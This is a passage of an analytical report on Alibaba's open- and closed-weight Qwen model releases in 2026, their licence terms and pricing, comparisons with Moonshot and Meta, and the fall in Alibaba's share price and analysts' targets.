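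Neither account of the departures mentions a dispute over releasing weights, and Alibaba continued to release open models afterwards. It released two open Qwen3.6 models in April. In August, with the AI teams now under Wu, it released an open Max model, which it had never done while Lin was there. These releases don't fit well with the idea that managers who wanted revenue pushed out engineers who wanted openness. Joe Tsai has credited his colleagues with the open releases, so losing some of them could still make such releases less likely. But the departures may have mattered more for the quality of later models than for their openness.

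### The first open Max model

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max as a paid service in early August 2026 and had published the weights by the middle of the month. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) called the release of the weights a return to open-sourcing top models after several closed flagships earlier in the year.

Competition was probably a major reason Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max openly. While Alibaba kept its earlier Max models closed, other Chinese labs took turns having the best open model. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max there a few days later. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 at 60 on its general index and Qwen3.8-Max at 58. Alibaba could not have charged much extra for a model that scored slightly below a free one,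 so it gave up less by making Qwen3.8-Max open.

The free, downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while the paid version also reads images and video and accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. The free version is also far too big for most people to run, so its weights are mainly useful to hosting companies and to researchers who want to train smaller models on its output.

The licence was also new. Before the release, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask major users for a share of their revenue. 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026) relayed the report and noted that the plan would extend Alibaba's charges from cloud hosting to high-earning commercial uses. Under the final licence, companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model, or an AI work assistant built on it, need a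 separate agreement once their annual revenue passes $50 million.

A bank of any size can run Qwen3.8-Max for its own staff without such an agreement. The rule is less clear for a cloud company. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* applies the $50 million threshold to the revenue of the service built on the model, while eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) applies it to the total revenue of the business. DigitalOcean, which hosts the model and takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, would need Alibaba's agreement on eWeek's reading. On the first reading, it would need one only if revenue from its Qwen service alone passed the threshold.

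Unlike Apache 2.0, the licence lets Alibaba collect something from its largest rivals when they host the model. The model is still open-weight, but the licence is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standards, which forbid discriminating between users or kinds of business.

eWeek sees the two Qwen3.8 licences as parts of one plan. Developers start with the free 27-billion-parameter model, outgrow it, and then either pay for Alibaba's cloud interface or negotiate a licence for the large one. This is a reasonable account of what Alibaba hopes for, but eWeek exaggerates when it says that any truly successful company eventually has to pay. Internal use is exempt, and so are certain single-purpose tools, which might well include a customer service chatbot like Airbnb's. A company that outgrows the small model can also switch to DeepSeek.

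### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and launched it fully on the 16th. Customers can use it only through Alibaba's cloud interface and apps, but Alibaba did not use the absence of rival hosts to charge more. The model costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max. It also uses about a quarter fewer parameters for each token (71 billion instead of 95 billion), so the price fell about as much as the computation.

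Closing a model can earn Alibaba more even at the same price, because other hosts can no longer sell access to it. Suppose Alibaba would win 40% of the paid traffic on an open Qwen4-Max and other hosts would win the rest. Closing the model would then earn Alibaba more unless over 60% of all those customers switched to a different model. Licence fees from the other hosts would lower that break-even point, as would any customers that openness attracts. Alibaba does not publish the figures needed to calculate this properly, but it must have some idea of them from hosting Qwen3.8-Max.

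How many customers would leave depends on how good the model is. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding tests and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The full results are less impressive. In *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, 박 (2026) counted 16 tests in Alibaba's announcement and found Qwen4-Max first in four. On one test of command-line work, it scored 48.5 to Kimi K3.1's 67.2. Qwen4-Max does look cheap to use. In Alibaba's own office-work test, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67.

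Alibaba didn't explain in its announcement why it kept the weights closed. According to 박, the post doesn't discuss releasing them. It says only that Max is the first Qwen4 model and that smaller open-source ones will follow.

Alibaba may have closed the model for safety, because nobody can withdraw weights after publishing them. DeepSeek has set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights, TechNode reported in December. Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's cyberattack skills and had trained it to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But it described these precautions as features of the model and did not connect them with closing it. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had also removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it later published. Closing a model also has a safety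 drawback, since outsiders can examine it less thoroughly. Cohere found the strange behaviour of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by running the weights on its own machine.

Alibaba kept its promise about smaller models within 18 days, releasing Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0 on 4 December. The model reads text, images and video and accepts prompts of more than a million tokens, so its free version is more complete in these respects than that of Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen's Hugging Face page lists 57 billion parameters, including the lookup table, but the model uses only about 3 billion for each token. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that it can run in 18 gigabytes of memory, which is roughly what the main 35 billion parameters need when compressed to half a byte each.

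It is also a good model for its size. On a newer and harder version of Artificial Analysis's index, it scored 25, five points more than Qwen3.8-27B and the highest of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Developers had hoped for a 27-billion-parameter successor, but the model they got on 4 December, the only open Qwen4 model at that point, was slightly different.

### A steady policy or a retreat

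Most of the record fits a steady policy of giving away small models and selling large ones. Alibaba has kept five of its six Max models closed and has released small ones in every generation, usually under Apache 2.0. It announced the closed Qwen4-Max and the upcoming small models in the same post. Even the January statement, which praised openness, mentioned proprietary models. Someone who had followed the releases closely would have had little reason to expect Alibaba to release the weights of Qwen4-Max.

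The policy also makes commercial sense. Small models are hard to sell because other developers give similar ones away and customers can run them on a laptop. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs a data centre, so most customers will pay a provider to run it, and Alibaba would like to be that provider. But the policy fits Tsai's argument less well, because the models Alibaba gives away need the least rented computing.

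The main evidence for a retreat from openness is Alibaba's handling of its larger models. Until early 2026 it released models with hundreds of billions of parameters under Apache 2.0. Later it released Qwen3.8-Max without some of its abilities and under a licence that restricts large sellers, and then it released no weights for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba's motive for selling has also grown. *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, published on the Financial Times' Chinese site (FT中文网), reports that Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by renting out chips and wanted a larger share of customers' spending through its proprietary products. Brian Wong, a former Alibaba executive, told the newspaper that companies that only build models and depend on paid interfaces or open-source communities will be in a difficult position.

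Qwen3.8-Max fits neither account well. A company with a fixed policy of selling its large models would not have published it, and neither would one steadily retreating from openness. Alibaba probably decides on each large model separately and considers what rivals are offering. Rivalry cannot fully explain its decisions, though, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was already open when Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max. Perhaps Alibaba thought it could sell Qwen4-Max despite Kimi, or had learned from hosting Qwen3.8-Max that openness brought in less than it cost.

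Overall, Alibaba's policy has been steady for its largest and smallest models, but it has retreated somewhat on those in between. The clearest test will be whether it releases a Qwen4 model of 100 to 400 billion parameters under Apache 2.0. If it does, talk of a retreat will look mistaken. If its largest freely licensed model is still about 35 billion parameters after a year, its "commitment to openness" will mean much less than it did when Alibaba wrote the phrase. Alibaba could also publish the weights of Qwen4-Max late. It took about two weeks to publish those of Qwen3.8-Max, but it had announced that release in advance.

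### Moonshot and Meta

Moonshot has been more open than Alibaba with its best models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes.

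This is the opposite of what Tsai's contrast between full-stack companies and those that only develop models would suggest. Moonshot has no cloud business like Alibaba's, yet it gives away its flagship. Part of the explanation is that Moonshot can still earn money when others host the model. The Kimi K3 licence requires any company that makes more than $20 million a year selling the model as a service to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which may take up to 30% of the revenue. Moonshot was also so short of computing in the summer that it stopped accepting new subscribers for a time, so a share of another host's revenue would bring in money from customers it could not have served itself.

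Alibaba is also short of chips, so the same reasoning could apply to it. But it has far more machines than Moonshot, and if it can fill them with customers for a closed model, it needs fees from other hosts less. Because it expects trouble getting enough chips, it may also want the revenue per machine that a popular closed model brings.

Meta has moved further away from open release than Alibaba has. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open release did Meta little harm because its business did not depend on selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release. FT中文网 says Meta later shifted its focus away from its open Llama models, much as Alibaba did with its own. The comparison is fair for Alibaba's flagship models but not for its small ones, which it was still releasing openly in December.

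Unlike Meta, Alibaba has a large cloud business that can sell computing to developers who adopt its models, which gives it a reason to keep releasing them openly. Meta gave up little revenue when it lost interest in developers using Llama. Llama has since lost most of its share of new derivative models, partly because developers could switch to Qwen. If Alibaba stopped releasing small models, Google, DeepSeek or another lab could replace Qwen in the same way, and Alibaba would lose any cloud customers those models bring in.

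## How investors judged Alibaba after January

Alibaba's shares closed at $83.31 in New York on 19 November 2026, half their close on 12 January. 凤凰网 puts the fall since the end of 2025 at about 43%. Investors lost their January enthusiasm within ten weeks, and analysts and journalists attributed the later falls mostly to profits, spending and chips.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Change since 12 January | Recent news |
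|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | about $166 | – | Reports of 700 million downloads |
| 20 March | about $122 | −26% | December-quarter results |
| 10 June | $115.38 | −31% | May statement on higher spending |
| 26 June | $94.81 | −43% | None obvious |
| 7 July | $98.14 | −41% | Eve of the July jump |
| 17 July | about $115 | −31% | July rally |
| 30 September | about $108 | −35% | Share sale; higher spending forecasts |
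| 11 November | about $101 | −39% | Eve of the chip sell-off |
| 19 November | $83.31 | −50% | American chip rules; September-quarter results |

### From the March results to the July rally

Alibaba reported in March that its adjusted earnings per share had fallen by about two-thirds from a year earlier. MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Trading Down 2% on Analyst Downgrade* attributes the drop to heavy spending on quick commerce and AI, and says management did not expect quick commerce to make a profit for several years. It also counts Qwen's popularity with developers as good news. Investors who sold that week could have known about Qwen's downloads and still thought profits mattered more.

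In May, Alibaba's managers said that spending would probably exceed the 380 billion yuan plan. The shares closed at $115.38 on 10 June (Ryder, 2026, *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Shares Gap Down*), 6% below their price on 20 March. If the statement lowered the share price, the drop was small or soon reversed.

The shares then lost 18% in just over two weeks, during which Alibaba published no results and no major Qwen release. Hupp (2026), in *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Sets New 12-Month Low*, reported a 52-week low on 23 June, and the shares kept falling until the 26th.

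Alibaba's shares rebounded in July about as fast as they had in January, this time without a download milestone to explain the jump. By late morning on 8 July they were up 10.6% on the day and 12.9% over three days, their best three-day run since 12 January, according to Dow Jones Newswires. The Daily Upside's *Alibaba Surges as Cheaper AI Undermines US Dominance* credits an earnings update, which came as investors were already moving money into Chinese AI. Baidu, Tencent and JD.com rose too.

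The Daily Upside mentions downloads but seems to confuse two kinds. It describes the $431 million Alibaba spent on Lunar New Year giveaways to get people to install the Qwen app, then says the strategy worked because Qwen had become the most downloaded AI model. But app installs do not count toward model downloads on Hugging Face.

### The open flagship and the share sale

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, its first open Max model, on 3 August and announced more than 3 billion downloads the same month. If investors put a high value on openness, this was a good time to show it. But the shares went from about $115 on 17 July, the price given by Garza (2026), in *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Shares Down 2.1%*, to about $108 at the end of September. (The second price comes from Hupp (2026), in *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Insider Fang Jiang Sells 885,272 Shares of Company Stock*. The insider received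 $13.55 for each ordinary share, and a US-listed share stands for eight.)

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, said on 23 August that he had sold his stake in Alibaba. His exit is weak evidence against Alibaba's open-source strategy, because the company also sold $10.2 billion of new shares that month. He had thought the shares expensive even before that offering, according to Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Says He Sold Alibaba*.

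When a company sells new shares at the market price, it receives cash for them, so the sale alone does not make each existing share worth less. Existing shares do lose value if investors expect the company to spend the cash badly, or if they conclude that the managers consider the shares overpriced. Alibaba planned to spend all the money on AI, so anyone who doubted the return on AI had a reason to sell.

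Those doubts were visible in September. According to Diertl's *Alibaba* (2026), the shares fell on the 23rd after Eddie Wu forecast higher spending on data centres at the Apsara conference. At the same conference a year earlier, Wu had promised to spend more than planned and the shares had reached a four-year high. Since then, investors had seen the spending reduce Alibaba's cash flow.

### The November fall

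The shares were still at about $101 on 11 November, according to *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Shares Down 1.2%* (Garza, 2026). The next day they fell as much as 7.3% in Hong Kong on worries that stricter American enforcement would cut Chinese cloud companies off from Nvidia's chips. GuruFocus' *Nvidia Chip Crackdown Fears Send Alibaba Shares Tumbling* describes a wider sell-off in Chinese AI stocks and quotes Julia Pan of UOB Kay Hian, who said the cloud companies had been stockpiling chips since early 2026 but that long restrictions could slow their research.

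Washington published its new chip rules on 16 November. By the close on 18 November, the day before Alibaba's results, its shares had fallen about 17% in five trading days.

The results did little further damage, although they were poor in several ways. 24/7 Wall St. reports that adjusted earnings per share were 8.10 yuan, 26.5% below the forecast. The fees that merchants pay Alibaba fell by 5%, but would have risen by 1% if the company had not changed how it accounts for subsidies. In January, Morgan Stanley had considered 3% growth in those fees disappointing.

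The quarter's loss on AI models and apps reduced Alibaba's profit immediately, whereas most of the cost of building data centres has yet to reach the profit figures. 24/7 Wall St. therefore oversimplifies when it attributes the earnings miss directly to data-centre construction.

Alibaba's shares fell 1.3% in New York on the day of the results, while the tech-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 2.25%. In Hong Kong the next morning, they were up 2.4% while the Hang Seng Tech index was down 3.9%. Perhaps investors had feared worse news about the chip rules, or were pleased that cloud revenue had grown 53%. 凤凰网 reports that Wu expected cloud growth to slow next year but return to more than 50% in 2028.

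More bad news about chips followed. On 23 November, the US government put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American goods, according to *#阿里巴巴 新聞*, a page of headlines on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. Alibaba's shares fell another 2.15% in New York on Friday 4 December, according to 东方财富网. Nvidia fell 7.8% the same day.

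### How much of the fall was the market's

Most of the fall in Alibaba's share price was probably part of a general decline in Chinese technology shares. The Hang Seng Tech index ended 2025 at about 5,500 and had fallen about 37% by 4 December, when it closed at 3,469, according to 金融界's *港股收评* (2026). By 19 November, Alibaba's shares had fallen about 43% since the start of the year. The dates are two weeks apart, so the comparison is rough.

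Alibaba also tends to move further than the index. When the index rose 5.55% on 5 November, Alibaba rose more than 8% (第一财经, *港股收盘｜恒指涨3.67% 阿里巴巴涨超8%*, 2026). When the index fell 1.4% on 4 December, Alibaba fell 2.8% in Hong Kong. If these moves are typical, the market's fall could account for all of Alibaba's.

However, AI also affects the market index, since the index includes other companies that need American chips and Alibaba is itself a large member. The comparison still suggests that investors were not punishing Alibaba for something specific to it, such as giving models away.

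Interest rates may also have influenced investors. Goldman Sachs' chief China equity strategist, Kinger Lau (刘劲津), expected the US Federal Reserve to make its last rate increase in March 2027. Higher rates make distant cash worth less today, which matters for a company whose cash from AI is years away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 now, and at 11% it is worth about $35. Lau also thought Chinese shares had become cheap. He said that when the MSCI China index had fallen to 10 times expected earnings or less, it had risen over the following year more than 80% of the time.

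### Price targets

Analysts cut their price targets far less than the shares fell. The average target fell 3%, from about $195 at the end of January to $189 on 20 March. The share price fell 28% over the same period, so the average target went from 15% above the share price to 54% above it.

JPMorgan lowered its target from $215 to $205 in March. According to Stock News' *JPMorgan Reiterates Overweight Rating on Alibaba-W*, it also cut its earnings forecast for the year to March 2027 by 5%, about the same percentage as the target, so it still valued Alibaba at roughly the same multiple of expected earnings.

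Jefferies was more worried about the cost of AI. It had started January with a target of $231 and now cut it from $212 to $185, but kept its Buy rating. *Alibaba shares fall after Jefferies cuts target on AI spending, non-core losses* gives two reasons for the cut, the 3 billion yuan promotion of the Qwen app and larger losses in "All Others", the segment that then included Alibaba's model research. Alibaba's shares fell 2.9% in Hong Kong on the news, while the Hang Seng index fell 0.6%. Jefferies was objecting to the cost of winning users for an app, which Alibaba would have had to spend money on even if its models were closed.

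In November, analysts disagreed about how chip supply would affect Alibaba. IT-Times' *Alibaba* (2026) reports that one broker cut its price target because it expected the cloud business to grow more slowly. Mizuho raised its target from $200 to $205 on the day of the results. It thought the American rules would delay Alibaba's growth without changing the case for the shares, and that a shortage of computing power could support cloud prices and margins.

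Mizuho's target was two and a half times the share price. A target that far above the price is little help in judging what investors will pay within a year, though the bank may be right about the business.

JPMorgan's $205 target shows how far the re-rating had reversed. The bank valued the shares at 16 times the earnings it expected in the year to March 2028, which implies earnings of about $12.80 a share. On that forecast, the shares traded at under 10 times earnings on 20 March and 6.5 times on 19 November. Investors presumably thought the forecast was too high, but they had clearly stopped paying extra for AI growth.

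### Whether the cloud came free

In a note of 24 March, JPMorgan argued that Alibaba's share price reflected the value of only its Chinese shopping business, not its cloud or quick commerce businesses. It expected the shopping business alone to earn about 196 billion yuan in the year to March 2027. The whole company was worth about $298 billion, or roughly 10 times that profit.

The argument depends on the choice of 10. A share price gives the value of the company as a whole, and investors might have been paying less for shopping and more for the cloud:

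value left for everything else = market value − multiple × shopping profit.

The table shows this calculation for several multiples, in billions of dollars, at about 7 yuan to the dollar. It uses JPMorgan's profit forecast for both months. The market value for November is the closing price multiplied by the average number of shares in the September quarter.

| Multiple of shopping profit | Value of shopping | Left in March, out of $298 billion | Left in November, out of about $200 billion |
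|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 186 | 88 |
| 6 | 168 | 130 | 32 |
| 8 | 224 | 74 | −24 |
| 10 | 280 | 18 | −80 |
| 14 | 392 | −94 | −192 |

If Alibaba's shopping business was worth 6 times its profit, investors in March were paying $130 billion for the rest of the company. That is about 6 times the cloud business's 2025 sales, close to a full price for the cloud. JPMorgan valued shopping at 14 times earnings and the cloud at 6 times expected sales, according to Wallstreetcn's *J.P. Morgan Alibaba Investor Day* (2026).

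A multiple of 10 was reasonable, since PDD and JD had traded at similar multiples in January. But JPMorgan's figure of 196 billion yuan leaves out the losses on quick commerce, which shareholders also bear. Alibaba's whole e-commerce group, including quick commerce, earned 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter. At that rate it would earn about 155 billion a year, a fifth less than JPMorgan's figure, although the December quarter is usually stronger. Investors had good reason to pay less than 10 times a profit that was hardly growing and was partly spent on subsidising meals.

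By November, JPMorgan's argument was much harder to dismiss. Even valuing the shopping business at 6 times its profit left only $32 billion of Alibaba's market value for the cloud and everything else, little more than one year of cloud sales. An Alibaba share cost $83.31, slightly less than the $84 per share at which Morgan Stanley had valued the cloud business alone in January.

JPMorgan thought Alibaba's cloud business could be worth $400 billion in five years if it met its target of $100 billion in revenue by then. Discounted at 10% a year, that is about $250 billion today, before allowing for the cost of the data centres or the chance of missing the target. The bank estimated that revenue would have to grow by about 47% a year to meet the target, but Wu now expects growth of 30% to 45% next year.

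A fast-growing business can also be worth very little. If Alibaba spends 100 yuan on servers and expects them to generate future cash worth 100 yuan today, the growth adds nothing for shareholders. The cloud business makes a profit, so valuing it at zero looks too low. But the cloud, AI models and apps together still lost money in the September quarter, and an investor who doubted that this would improve might pay almost nothing for all of them combined.

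In March, JPMorgan said that before paying much more for the shares, investors would want faster cloud growth, clearer income from AI, and margins that held up despite the spending. Alibaba delivered all three. Cloud growth rose from 36% to 53%, the company began reporting its AI-related revenue, and the cloud margin reached 14.5%. The shares still fell by about a third between 20 March and 19 November. Either investors wanted something else, such as cash, or the chip rules and the falling market outweighed the good news.

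### What the fall had to do with open models

In March, Alibaba's managers made much the same case for open models to JPMorgan as Joe Tsai does. The bank reported their argument but did not put a value on the open models. It had doubts about how soon the profits would arrive, and would have had the same doubts about a company with closed models.

The link could be indirect. If free models had brought in many more paying customers, Alibaba might have used up less cash, and investors might have been more patient. But the chip shortage would have limited any extra revenue, and delivery losses would have used up cash anyway.

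Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model on 16 November, the same day the United States published its chip rules, so the share price reaction is weak evidence of whether investors cared about openness. Without the chip rules, a fall would have suggested that they valued openness highly, and a rise that they wanted Alibaba to charge for its best work.
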